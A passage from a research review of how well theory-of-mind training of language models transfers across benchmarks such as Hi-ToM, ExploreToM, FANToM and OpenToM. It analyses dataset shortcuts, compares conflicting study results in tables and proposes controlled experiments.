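or about 75%. In Shapira and colleagues' sample of 400 ToMi questions, always giving the most common answer scored 56%. Measured against that, 75% is a 19-point improvement, just short of the audit's own threshold.

ToMi's belief questions may still have shortcuts. After fine-tuning on ToMi, GPT-3 Curie lost about 40 points on false-belief questions when Sclar and colleagues reworded the sentences describing people's departures. This is stronger evidence of shortcuts than the 75% figure because it comes from the false-belief questions themselves. An audit that scored belief and control questions separately would show whether shortcuts work on the belief questions.

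FANToM includes questions of the form "Does this person know ...?" A rule that answers "yes" if the person's name appears in the shortened version of the conversation gets 85% of them right. This version contains only the part around one person's absence, so most of the people named in it were there to hear the information. In that sense the rule is a rough version of the correct reasoning. It would probably fail on the full conversation, where everyone speaks at some point.

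The other rule, for factual questions with two options, is to reject an option that says the text "does not provide" the information. This is always right and requires no reading of the conversation. Together, the two rules score 86% on the questions they cover, but again some of those questions are not about beliefs.

The factual rule could still affect training. Sarangi and Salam added factual and true-belief questions to their FANToM training items to discourage the model from exploiting patterns. If the factual questions included the "does not provide" option, the model could have earned the reward on them without learning anything about the conversation.

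### What small models can learn

Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, looked for shortcuts without trying to identify the rules behind them. They reviewed 16 papers that introduced theory-of-mind datasets and asked whether each had done "machine validation", their term for any check that a model's score doesn't come from patterns a machine could exploit but a person wouldn't use. Researchers can build such checks into a dataset, for example with questions that reveal when a model relies on a certain cue, or they can examine the finished data.

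Almost all the papers checked for problems that people would notice, but fewer than half did machine validation. The five papers that found a model that beat people on at least one measure did no machine validation. Soubki and Rambow conclude that the datasets with high scores are easier than the others, probably because they contain exploitable patterns.

The comparison is rough and covers only sixteen papers. Four had no human score, so Soubki and Rambow estimated whether models were above or below people. The EPITOME dataset counts as "superhuman" because the model beat people on one measure, although it averaged 58.9% and people averaged 70.6%. Models would also beat people on a task that is easy but not flawed, even after careful validation.

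Soubki and Rambow then trained three small language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Flan-T5-base, on four of the datasets. These have about 110 to 250 million parameters, far fewer than the models in the transfer experiments. If models this small score nearly 100% on a dataset, the dataset probably has an easy solution.

| Dataset | Questions | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM | yes/no | 65.8% |
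| FANToM | two options | 49.3% |
| Common-ToM (real human conversations) | all | 61.3% |
| BigToM | initial belief not stated | 96.7% |
| BigToM | initial belief stated | 92.8% |
| SimpleToM | what the character is aware of | 100% |
| SimpleToM | judging the character's behaviour | 100% |
| SimpleToM | predicting the behaviour | 96.6% |

SimpleToM's characters are always unaware of some important fact, so the answer to "Is she aware of it?" is always "no". Models probably get perfect scores by learning to give that answer, which they can do without using the story.

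The BigToM result is harder to interpret. The same story about Noor and the milk can appear in several versions, with different questions. Soubki and Rambow kept all the questions about each SimpleToM scenario in either the training data or the test data, but they do not describe doing this for BigToM. The models may therefore have trained on versions of the same stories they were tested on. Even so, BigToM is much easier to learn than FANToM for models of this size.

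A shortcut in BigToM can explain a transfer gain on BigToM only if the source dataset teaches the same shortcut. Sclar and colleagues trained a model on ExploreToM, and its BigToM score rose by 6 points. The training data included no BigToM answers, so the model could have learned a BigToM shortcut only if that shortcut also worked on ExploreToM.

The small models' low scores on FANToM are not reassuring, because these models seem to have failed to learn the task at all. They stayed at the level of guessing, while a larger Flan-T5 model that Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned on FANToM answered 93.4% of the multiple-choice belief questions correctly. One likely reason is that the small models could read at most 512 tokens, about half of a typical full FANToM conversation. They also did much worse on yes/no questions than the 85% that Zhong and colleagues report for their name rule, so a weak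 model can miss a pattern that a short program can use.

Hi-ToM shows another limitation of judging a dataset by how well untrained models do. GPT-4 scored only about 59% on it, and Soubki and Rambow put it among the datasets where models probably don't beat people. Yet it has the most accurate shortcut in Zhong and colleagues' audit. A dataset that is hard for an untrained model can still contain a pattern that the model will learn when trained with rewards or correct answers, and for transfer experiments this matters more than whether the dataset is easy for untrained models.

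If a small model does very well on Soubki and Rambow's test, the dataset probably has a problem. They acknowledge that if the small model does badly, the dataset may still contain patterns that a larger model could exploit.

### Training on a dataset that failed the audit

Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM and tested them on new ExploreToM questions and on Hi-ToM. They used supervised fine-tuning on answers and two versions of reinforcement learning, one with written reasoning and one without.

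| Training | 3B: ExploreToM | 3B: Hi-ToM | 7B: ExploreToM | 7B: Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 38.5% | 62.0% | 43.6% |
| Supervised | 96.4% | 32.5% | 95.8% | 34.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 93.2% | 31.3% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, answers only | 95.8% | 32.0% | 96.1% | 34.0% |

Every trained model scored above 93% on ExploreToM but dropped 6 to 10 points on Hi-ToM. Because this happened with all three training methods and both model sizes, Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to the data rather than the training method.

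The researchers see two more signs of shortcut learning. On OpenToM, the 7B model scored about 6 points higher than the 3B model after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning with reasoning. On ExploreToM, size made almost no difference, and they suggest this is because a simple rule doesn't need a large model. Reinforcement learning with reasoning also ranked first among the methods on OpenToM but last on ExploreToM.

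Both signs could also be ceiling effects. All the ExploreToM scores lie between 93% and 96%, which leaves little room for a larger model or a better method to show an advantage. Some official answers to the infilled stories are also debatable.

The losses on Hi-ToM need a different explanation, and the last-container rule is a plausible candidate. He and colleagues report that about 25% of Hi-ToM's correct answers appear in the last quarter of the story, so naming the last container would be right roughly a quarter of the time at best. If both models used this rule on half of the questions, the expected changes would be half the difference between the rule's accuracy and each model's earlier score:

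7B: 0.5 × (25 − 43.6) = −9.3 points

3B: 0.5 × (25 − 38.5) = −6.8 points

The actual losses were 8.3 to 9.6 points for the 7B model and 6.0 to 7.2 for the 3B model. The fit is good, but nobody measured how often the models used the rule. I chose one half because it fits these losses.

 Looking at whether the models' wrong answers on Hi-ToM were usually the last container mentioned would be a direct test.

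The experiment also lacks a comparison that would isolate the effect of the shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues tested their OpenToM-trained models on ToMATO and ExploreToM, not on Hi-ToM, so the comparison between clean and flawed training data changes the test set as well as the training set. ExploreToM and Hi-ToM also differ in other ways, including answer format and depth of nesting. A better controlled experiment would train one model on ordinary ExploreToM items and another on the same number of ExploreToM items, chosen so that the last-container rule usually gives the wrong answer, then test both on Hi-ToM.

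Hi-ToM failed the same audit, so scores on it are hard to interpret. A lower score shows that the models hadn't learned Hi-ToM's shortcut from ExploreToM, but they may not have become worse at tracking beliefs. Training on ExploreToM also sometimes raises the score. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Sclar and colleagues trained on ExploreToM gained 29 points on Hi-ToM.

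## Why do studies of the same pair of datasets disagree?

Three studies trained a model on ExploreToM and tested it on Hi-ToM. The Hi-ToM score rose by 29 points in Sclar and colleagues' experiment, but fell by 8 to 10 points in Zhong and colleagues' and by 7 points in Sarangi and Salam's. The models were similar in size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The most likely reasons for the disagreement are the amount of training data, the model family and how each study ran the Hi-ToM test. These all differed between the studies, so the published results can't show how much each one contributed.

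### The three set-ups

Two studies can both train on "ExploreToM" and use very different data, because ExploreToM is a program that generates stories. Sclar and colleagues generated 79,700 training items for their own model. They released a much smaller sample, in which Lu and colleagues counted 13,309 questions about 619 raw stories. The sample also includes stories in which someone watches in secret, which Sclar and colleagues left out of their training set.

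| | Sclar and colleagues | Zhong and colleagues | Sarangi and Salam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B (also 3B) | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Training items | 79,700 | not reported | 900 |
| Passes through the data | not reported | 2 | up to 10 |
| Stories | raw and infilled | not reported | infilled only |
| Share of items that require theory of mind | not reported | not reported | 70% |
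| Training method | supervised, answers only | supervised, answers only; reinforcement learning with and without reasoning | reinforcement learning with reasoning |
| Form of the trained answer | short answer | short phrase or option letter, after reasoning in one version | reasoning, then an answer between tags |
| Hi-ToM prompt | not reported | not reported | 15 answer options |
| Hi-ToM orders tested | not reported | not reported | 1 to 4 |
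| Training runs behind each score | one | average of three | one |
| Hi-ToM before | 30% | 43.6% | 44.4% with reasoning, 40.6% without |
| Hi-ToM after | 59% | 34.0% to 35.3% | 37.1% |

Zhong and colleagues probably used mostly raw ExploreToM stories. Their 7B model scored 95.8% on new ExploreToM questions after supervised fine-tuning. That would be surprisingly high for infilled stories, where a human reader agreed with only 89% of the official answers and Sarangi and Salam's trained model scored 85.1%. Lu and colleagues' 7B model, trained on raw stories, scored 96.0% on raw stories and 78.0% on infilled ones.

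### Differences that cannot explain the change of sign

The training method doesn't explain the disagreement, because Zhong and colleagues' models lost points with all three methods, including the one Sclar and colleagues used. Model size probably doesn't explain it either, since Zhong and colleagues' 3B and 7B models both lost points and the Llama model is only slightly larger than 7B.

Theory of mind was required for 70% of Sarangi and Salam's items, so a shortage of questions about differing beliefs doesn't explain their result. Sclar and colleagues don't give this share for their main training set. In the data they generated to test models, the answer to about half of the questions depended on which person the question was about. Their experiment on this share tested models only on ToMi, so it doesn't show how much the share matters for Hi-ToM.

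Hi-ToM's stories are bare lists of events, so the version of the stories used in training might matter. A model trained only on flowing prose gets no practice with such lists, which could have hurt Sarangi and Salam's model. But if Zhong and colleagues did use raw stories, their models had that practice and still lost points.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for some results than for others. Lu and colleagues trained the long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 items, and it scored 80.5%, 68.0% and 86.5% on Hi-ToM. There is no obvious reason why training on 1,600 items should give a lower score than training on 800, so scores from single training runs may vary by 10 points or more. Variation of that size could explain Sarangi and Salam's 7-point loss. It is a less likely explanation for Sclar and colleagues' 29-point gain, which is much larger, or for Zhong and colleagues'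 losses, each of which is an average over three runs.

### How the baseline can turn a gain into a loss

Untrained models' scores on Hi-ToM vary a great deal between studies. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Study | How the untrained model answered | Orders | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | directly | 0 to 4 | 27.8% |
| Oh and colleagues | after writing an if-then rule | 0 to 4 | 43.0% |
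| Sarangi and Salam | directly | 1 to 4 | 40.6% |
| Sarangi and Salam | after reasoning | 1 to 4 | 44.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | probably after reasoning | not reported | 43.6% |
| Lu and colleagues | after reasoning | 0 to 4 | 52.2% |

The scores span 24 points, and Oh and colleagues produced a 15-point difference by changing only the prompt. Some of the other differences come from the choice of questions. Lu and colleagues' average includes questions about where the object really is, while Sarangi and Salam's doesn't. The prompts also differ in whether they list the answer options and whether they include Hi-ToM's rules about lying and trust. Lu and colleagues left the rules out when testing untrained models because the rules didn't help and sometimes lowered the score.

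*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, the first version of Sarangi and Salam's paper, gives separate scores for each order. These scores show how much the choice of baseline and questions matters.

| Order | Untrained, direct answer | Untrained, reasoning first | Trained on ExploreToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49.2% | 65.8% | 59.2% |
| Second | 41.7% | 48.3% | 41.7% |
| Third | 35.8% | 29.2% | 25.0% |
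| Fourth | 35.8% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Average | 40.6% | 44.4% | 37.1% |

Compared with the untrained model answering directly, the trained model did better on first-order questions, the same on second-order ones and worse on the rest. ExploreToM has no questions above second order. If Sarangi and Salam had tested only first- and second-order questions, they would have reported a gain of 5 points with direct answers as the baseline and a loss of almost 7 with the reasoning baseline.

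The overall loss is 7.3 points against the reasoning baseline, which is the fairer comparison. If there were 120 questions per order, as seems likely from the percentages, a loss that large would rarely come from the chance selection of questions. The 3.5-point loss against direct answers could easily be due to chance.

The baseline may also explain part of Zhong and colleagues' result. They rate the quality of the untrained model's written reasoning on OpenToM and ToMATO, and the accuracy they list with these ratings matches their main results. This suggests that the untrained model also reasoned before answering on Hi-ToM. The supervised model had learned to answer directly, so some of its drop in accuracy could come from no longer reasoning.

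The model trained to reason with reinforcement learning lost 8.3 points, which seems to count against this explanation. However, Zhong and colleagues say that a model overfitted to ExploreToM's shortcuts needs only a few tokens to reach an answer. If the reinforcement-learning model had also almost stopped reasoning, the same explanation could apply to all three training methods. A score for the untrained model would show how much of the loss remains when that model also answers directly, without reasoning first.

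Sclar and colleagues' gain is much too large for a low baseline to explain. Other studies report scores of 33.9% and 41.4% for the same Llama model before training on ExploreToM. Even from the higher of these, reaching 59% would be a gain of almost 18 points. The three studies therefore disagree about the model's score after training (59% versus 34% to 37%) as well as its score before.

### Data, model family or test?

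Sclar and colleagues trained on 79,700 items, almost 90 times as many as Sarangi and Salam's 900. Even with ten passes, Sarangi and Salam's model saw at most 9,000 stories with questions, most of them repeats. A rule that fits 900 items is easier to learn than one that fits 79,700, so more data could push a model towards tracking who saw what.

Oh and colleagues' results suggest that the amount of data matters. They fine-tuned the same Llama model on 720 items from Hi-ToM itself, and its score rose from 33.9% to only 46.7%. Training on Hi-ToM should help more than training on a different dataset, so the higher score Sclar and colleagues reported may be due to their much larger number of training items. Or they may have used an easier version of the test, perhaps one without the deepest questions.

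Including reality questions would make the test easier, but it can't account for the whole gain. They make up one fifth of Hi-ToM, so even if the model went from getting all of them wrong to getting all of them right, its score on the full dataset would rise by only 20 points. Leaving out third- and fourth-order questions could have a larger effect, since the remaining questions would be no more deeply nested than those in the training data.

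There is also evidence against the simple explanation that the models had too little training data. Zhong and colleagues' models scored around 95% on new ExploreToM questions, so they had already learned most of what they needed to do well on that dataset. More items could raise their Hi-ToM scores only by changing how they reached their answers. A larger set might do this by including more stories in which a shortcut fails, but nobody has trained the same model on ExploreToM sets of different sizes and tested it on Hi-ToM.

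The model family could also matter, since the model that improved was a Llama and the ones that got worse were Qwens. Both families can learn Hi-ToM when trained on it. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B from 27.8% to 49.4%, a larger gain than the Llama model made, so Qwen models are not unusually bad at learning the task. But the two families might still learn different things from ExploreToM, which this experiment didn't test.

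No published study appears to have replicated any of the three results. The closest is by Lu and colleagues, whose 7B model rose from 52.2% to 87.3% on Hi-ToM after supervised fine-tuning, but 2,000 of its 3,200 training items were Hi-ToM-style questions. Those items probably caused most of the gain, since in Sarangi and Salam's experiments, adding ExploreToM to Hi-ToM training made almost no difference (81.2% with it and 82.9% without).

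### Does OpenToM improve or not?

After training on ExploreToM, Sclar and colleagues' model improved slightly on OpenToM, from an F1 of 0.39 to 0.46. Sarangi and Salam's model barely improved, from 59.2% to 60.0%. These results may not conflict. Sarangi and Salam's model gained 4.7 points over the untrained model's direct answers, and this comparison is probably closer to Sclar and colleagues', since they trained their model to give short answers.

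Average F1 can also change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the right answer to 80 of 100 questions is "no". A model that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 80% and an average F1 of 0.44. If it instead gets 70 of the "no" questions and 10 of the "yes" questions right, its accuracy is still 80%, but its average F1 rises to 0.69. A model can therefore raise its F1 just by giving a rare answer more often. This couldn't happen in the same way in Sarangi and Salam's test, because they chose questions with equal numbers of each correct answer. They also used OpenToM's longer stories and left out the questions about attitudes.

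### A gain on a dataset with shortcuts

After reinforcement learning on OpenToM, Zhong and colleagues' model gained 9 points on ExploreToM and 2.9 on ToMATO. The ExploreToM gain is weaker evidence of transfer, despite being larger, because ExploreToM had failed their audit.

The model hadn't trained on ExploreToM, so it can't have learned that dataset's quirks from its answers. But 58% of the ExploreToM questions in the audit ask about a room, and a simple rule answers nearly all of these correctly. The untrained model must have missed many of these easy questions. If it had answered 98% of them correctly, as the simple rule does, its overall score of 62% would mean that it got only about 12% of the container questions right. Getting better at room questions could therefore produce the whole gain:

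9 / 0.58 = 15.5 points

Accuracy on room questions would have to rise by that much if accuracy on container questions stayed the same. The model could improve this way by reading the story more carefully or formatting its answers better, without any change in how it handles beliefs. Separate scores for the two kinds of question would show whether only the room questions improved.

ToMATO passed the audit and has no rooms or containers, so even the small improvement there is harder to explain in this way.

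### The smallest experiment that would settle the main disagreement

As a first step, researchers could test the existing models, with no new training, on the same Hi-ToM questions with the same prompt. They could compare each model with its untrained version, both with and without reasoning. Zhong and colleagues have promised to release their code and model weights. If the disagreement disappeared, the cause would be differences in how the studies ran the test.

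If it remained, four training conditions would be enough to separate the other two main explanations. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would each be trained separately on 900 and on 79,700 ExploreToM items. The smaller set should be a random sample of the larger one, so both have the same mix of stories and questions. Supervised fine-tuning on answers is the natural method because it has produced both a gain and a loss. Three runs per condition would make 12 training runs in total.

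| Result on Hi-ToM | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both models gain with the large set and lose with the small one | amount of training data |
| Llama gains and Qwen loses with either set | model family |
| Only Llama with the large set gains | both matter |
| All four conditions gain, or all four lose | something else in the earlier training data or settings |

Researchers should also report each order separately. If the amount of data turned out to matter, they could add a condition that repeats the 900 items about 89 times, so that the model trains for as long as it did on the large set. This could show whether the benefit came from more varied stories or just from longer training.

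## How far does training carry: deeper nesting, new question formats and other mental states?

Transfer results are hard to interpret partly because a new dataset changes many things at once. Some experiments change less. They ask more deeply nested questions about the same stories, change only the form of the answer, or move the same plot from a house to a spaceship. Training on shallow questions often improves scores on deeper ones, and the improvement mostly persists in a new setting, but a new question format can eliminate it. There is much less evidence on whether training on questions about beliefs helps with questions about emotions or intentions.

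### Training on one order at a time

Sarangi and Salam also trained copies of their model on different orders of Hi-ToM, again with 900 items each, and tested every copy on all four orders. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* gives these scores:

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, reasons first | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
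| first | 75.0% | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| second | 41.7% | 67.5% | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| third | 43.3% | 59.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| fourth | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| first and second | 75.8% | 75.8% | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| first to third | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| all four | 63.3% | 71.7% | 85.8% | 94.2% |

If there were 120 questions per order, differences of up to about 12 points between two models could be chance. Training on first-order questions alone therefore had no clear effect on any order. Training on only second-, third- or fourth-order questions raised third- and fourth-order scores by 37 to 52 points but lowered first-order scores by 23 to 31. The model trained only on fourth-order questions became much worse at questions about where one person thinks an object is, even though the stories and the answer format hadn't changed.

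The model trained on the first three orders did best on fourth-order questions, which were not in its training data. Adding fourth-order items to the training did not change that score.

### Why a score that rises with difficulty points to a shortcut

A model that works through a nested question layer by layer has another chance to make a mistake at each extra layer. If it gets each layer right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it answers a fourth-order question correctly with probability p⁴. The model trained on three orders scored 73.3% on first-order questions, so with p = 0.733 it would get 29% of fourth-order questions right. Layers often depend on the same event, so the true figure could be much higher, but it's hard to see why four layers would be easier than one.

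Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model found patterns in the template stories that become more useful as the order increases. One candidate is to always answer with the object's location when the first person left the room, whoever the question is about. This is a cruder version of the earliest-exit rule from the audit of Hi-ToM. In a simple one-room story without messages, five people leave one after another, each with an even chance of moving the object before leaving. The right answer is where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. The more people a question names, the more likely it is to include the first person to leave, in which case the cruder rule gives the right answer.

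If a question names k people and the earliest of them is the jth person to leave, the crude rule still works as long as nobody from the second to the jth moved the object. Ignoring cases where someone puts the object back, its accuracy is

Σⱼ [C(5 − j, k − 1) / C(5, k)] × (1/2)^(j − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from n. For a fourth-order question this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

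| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude rule, calculated | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| Model trained on fourth order only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The model's scores are 4 to 9 points below the rule's and rise in the same way. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out Hi-ToM's messages and longer stories. Researchers could check whether the model's wrong first-order answers usually name the object's location at the first exit.

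The model trained on three orders must have learned something better, since the crude rule would get only about 39% of first-order questions right. A more charitable explanation for its rising scores is also possible. Lu and colleagues print a story in which Ella leaves a room while a tomato is in a red envelope. Others move the tomato, and later Benjamin privately tells Ella that it is in a blue bathtub. Under Hi-ToM's rules, Ella believes Benjamin because he left the room after her, so the answer to "Where does Ella think the tomato is?" is the bathtub. But the answer to "Where does Gracie think William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is?" is the envelope, because Gracie and William don't know about the message.

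A private message between two people can't change the answer to a question that also names somebody else, so it matters only for first- and second-order questions. A model that perfectly tracked what everyone saw but ignored what they told each other would therefore make more mistakes on first-order questions than on fourth-order ones, even though it had learned something true about beliefs. Separate scores for stories with and without messages would help test whether this explains scores that rise with order.

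Models without special training can also score higher on higher-order questions. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) translated parts of three theory-of-mind datasets from English into four other languages. On the FANToM part, most of the models tested did better on second-order false-belief questions than on first-order ones. The loss of 31 points after training only on fourth-order questions is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the rising scores are.

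### Deeply nested questions that need only one event

A question can name four people without requiring four steps of reasoning. You et al. give the example "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four watched the cake's last move together, the answer is the place it was moved to.

They measure this by breaking the question into shorter ones: what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. For each of these they find the latest event that settles it, s₁ to sₖ. The effective order is the number of different events:

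r = |{s₁, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

The cake question has k = 4 but r = 1. The results for Hi-ToM show how rarely its deeper questions need a separate event for every layer:

| Order | Average effective order | Questions where every layer needs its own event | Answer matches a shorter question or the object's final location |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 100% | 50.0% |
| Second | 1.40 | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| Third | 1.68 | 9.2% | 79.2% |
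| Fourth | 2.07 | 2.5% | 85.0% |

The last column shows that a model can skip some of the layers and often still be right. It would have to know which shorter question to answer, though, so a simple rule wouldn't necessarily score 85% on fourth-order questions. The average effective order still rises, so these figures explain why fourth-order questions may be only a little harder than first-order ones, but not why they would be easier.

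Many second-order questions in other training data can also be answered with a first-order lookup. Only 36.2% of ToMi's second-order questions and 6.6% of ExploreToM's depend on two different events, so a model trained on ExploreToM gets very little practice with second-order beliefs that require more than that lookup.

People scored 6.7% on fourth-order questions in HopToM, where every layer of nesting needs its own event, but 41.7% on control questions of the same order that allowed a shallower solution.

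### A model with half a billion parameters

Lu and colleagues also left fourth-order questions out of training, then tested their five Qwen2.5 models on 600 of them.

| Model | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 86.2% |
| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 94.0% |
| 7B, long-context version | 17.8% | 94.5% | 93.7% |

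With either method, a 0.5B-parameter model did far better than the much larger DeepSeek-v3, which scored 58.7% without this training. Yet after reinforcement learning, the same small model scored only 54% on ToMi, where no question goes beyond second order. It should have done much better on ToMi if it had learned a general way of working through nested beliefs.

In the tomato story, this model answered the fourth-order question correctly but wrote only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, copying the words from the instructions. The tomato starts and ends in the red envelope, so naming its first or last location would also have been correct.

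Nine of the ten trained models scored higher on the fourth-order questions than on Hi-ToM as a whole. Errors in Hi-ToM's released answer key may explain part of the difference, since Lu and colleagues generated the fourth-order questions separately. But two research groups have found that fourth-order questions become unusually easy after training on the lower orders. Supervised fine-tuning on only 800 items brought the 0.5B model to 80.3%, which suggests that whatever it learned was simple.

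### From first to second order on OpenToM and ToMATO

OpenToM and ToMATO passed the shortcut audit, so they are better tests of deeper nesting, though they only go up to second order. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on first-order questions alone and tested it on second-order ones. Comparing this result with their main experiment, which trained on both orders, shows how much better the model could have done on second-order questions.

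| Training on OpenToM | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 45.7% |
| Supervised, first order only | 93.0% | 65.3% |
| Supervised, both orders | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, first order only | 95.0% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, both orders | 95.0% | 87.7% |

Both methods transferred to the untrained order, and scores fell as nesting deepened, as expected if a second layer makes a question harder. Zhong and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better, because its second-order score was 9 points higher.

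After training only on first-order questions, models trained with reinforcement learning scored 9 points higher on second-order questions than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. But reinforcement learning also led by about 10 points when both methods trained on second-order questions. Training on first-order questions alone produced 68% of the improvement from training on both orders with reinforcement learning, and 62% with supervised fine-tuning. Most of the 9-point lead may therefore reflect better performance on these second-order questions generally, rather than better transfer.

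The results also depended on the type of question. Reinforcement learning raised the score on yes/no questions about whether an object is still in its original place from 51% to 84%, and the score on questions about its exact location from 33% to 59%. With supervised fine-tuning, these scores reached only 76% and 44%. A model can improve on yes/no questions partly by learning how to answer that format, so the exact-location scores are better evidence about belief tracking.

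On ToMATO, training on first-order questions raised the score on second-order questions from 62.2% to 81.7% with supervised fine-tuning and to 84.8% with reinforcement learning. About three quarters of the difference between the two methods came from questions about knowledge, and they scored the same on questions about desires and emotions.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested whether this kind of generalisation needs a pretrained model. They trained small networks from scratch using only Sally-Anne stories with first-order questions. Their main model, with 0.37 billion parameters, got nearly 100% of these questions right. On second-order questions with three possible containers, its average accuracy ranged from 56% to 79% depending on the story's complexity, and on third-order questions it ranged from 46% to 69%. Guessing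 would give 33%.

These networks had no skills before training, so they must have learned whatever they used from first-order examples. Their scores also fell as nesting deepened, unlike those on Hi-ToM. However, random guessing, which scores 33%, is a weak baseline. A network that ignored one of the names and reported the other person's belief would also beat it, because people in a story often share a belief. Comparing the networks with that strategy would show how much of their success requires tracking nested beliefs.

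### The same conversations with a different question

FANToM provides a test in which only the question changes. Sarangi and Salam trained models on questions that offered two accounts of what someone in the conversation believes. They then asked the models to list everyone who knew a piece of information, or everyone who could answer a question about it.

| Training | Two-option questions | All list questions | Who can answer? | Who knows? |
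|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, reasons first | 27.0% | 43.0% | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| FANToM | 91.5% | 40.9% | 38.3% | 43.4% |
| FANToM and Hi-ToM | 93.0% | 44.0% | 46.8% | 41.2% |
| FANToM and ExploreToM | 91.0% | 43.6% | 41.2% | 46.0% |
| All three | 92.0% | 41.8% | 34.8% | 48.8% |

All four trained models scored above 90% on the two-option questions, but their list scores stayed within about 2 points of the untrained model's. They would seem to have gained 11 to 14 points if compared with the untrained model's direct answers, which scored 29.6%.

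A list is harder because the model has to be right about several people. If it judged each of four people correctly 92% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the whole list right 0.92⁴ = 72% of the time. The trained models scored far below that. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had learned a rigid way of answering one type of question, not a flexible record of who believes what.

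All four models also got better at listing who knows something and worse at listing who can answer a question, although the two lists should usually contain the same people. Some of the individual changes are small enough to be chance, but if training had given the models a usable record of who heard what, both scores should have risen.

### New settings and languages

Changing the setting hurts performance less. Zhong and colleagues trained a video-capable version of Qwen2.5 on MMToM-QA, which asks about people's goals and beliefs using videos and written descriptions of activities in an apartment. They tested it in five other settings: Andersen's fairy tales, ancient Egypt, outer space, the Wild West and a medieval castle. They also had GPT-5 rewrite OpenToM's household stories to take place in a hospital, a museum and an airport.

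| Training | MMToM-QA: apartment | MMToM-QA: new environments | OpenToM: household | OpenToM: new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 47.8% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Supervised | 74.3% | 67.0% | 83.1% | 76.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.3% | 80.9% | 89.1% | 88.2% |

Both methods kept most of their gains. Supervised fine-tuning lost about 7 points in each case and reinforcement learning only 1 to 2, so the supervised models seem to have depended more on details of the original settings. These results are evidence that the models didn't rely on memorised household vocabulary. They don't rule out shortcuts based on the plot, such as the order of events, because the OpenToM rewriting deliberately kept the logic of each story.

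Training can also carry over between languages. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on one language at a time and tested them on FANToM belief questions in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. Training in one language usually improved scores in another, and training in French gave the best result in English. What the models learned was therefore not tied to particular English words.

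### From one kind of video to another

In *Reality vs Counterfactual*, Hou, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training carries over to a different video dataset. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 872 questions from EgoToM, which uses 30-second clips from a camera worn by someone doing an everyday task. The model had to infer the wearer's goal, belief or next action. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score on new EgoToM questions from 54.7% to 82.7%, and adding a reward meant to make it use the order of events raised the score to 84.7%.

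They then tested the models on EgoTaskQA, another collection of first-person videos, with 30 videos in each of four categories.

| EgoTaskQA category | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| How actions depend on each other | 43.3% | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Beliefs | 53.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Next action | 63.3% | 56.7% | 63.3% |
| Next action and its effect on an object | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
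| Average | 51.7% | 52.5% | 57.5% |

If each video had one question, the best model answered 69 of 120 correctly, compared with 62 before training. The seven extra correct answers could easily be due to chance. Four of them were in the belief category, where one would hope to see improvement, but that category has only 30 questions, too few to show that the improvement is real. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score by 28 points on EgoToM but by less than 1 on EgoTaskQA, a gap similar to those in the text experiments.

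The extra reward works like the bonus in *TimeHC-RL*, so a model that ignored the order of events could still collect it.

### From beliefs to emotions, intentions and attitudes

The clearest experiment would train a model only on belief questions and report separate scores for other mental states. None of the transfer experiments described so far does this. Sclar and colleagues' training on ExploreToM slightly raised the overall OpenToM score, but that score combines questions about locations with questions about attitudes. Sarangi and Salam left OpenToM's attitude questions out of their test.

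A result from Zhong and colleagues suggests that better answers about beliefs don't automatically improve answers about attitudes. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model on all of OpenToM's question types, but told it to answer without reasoning. Its score on first-order questions about exactly where a character thinks an object is rose from 48% to 93%. Its score on questions about how a character feels about the object being moved stayed at 36%, even though the training included them. When the model reasoned before answering, the same kind of training raised the attitude score to 76%.

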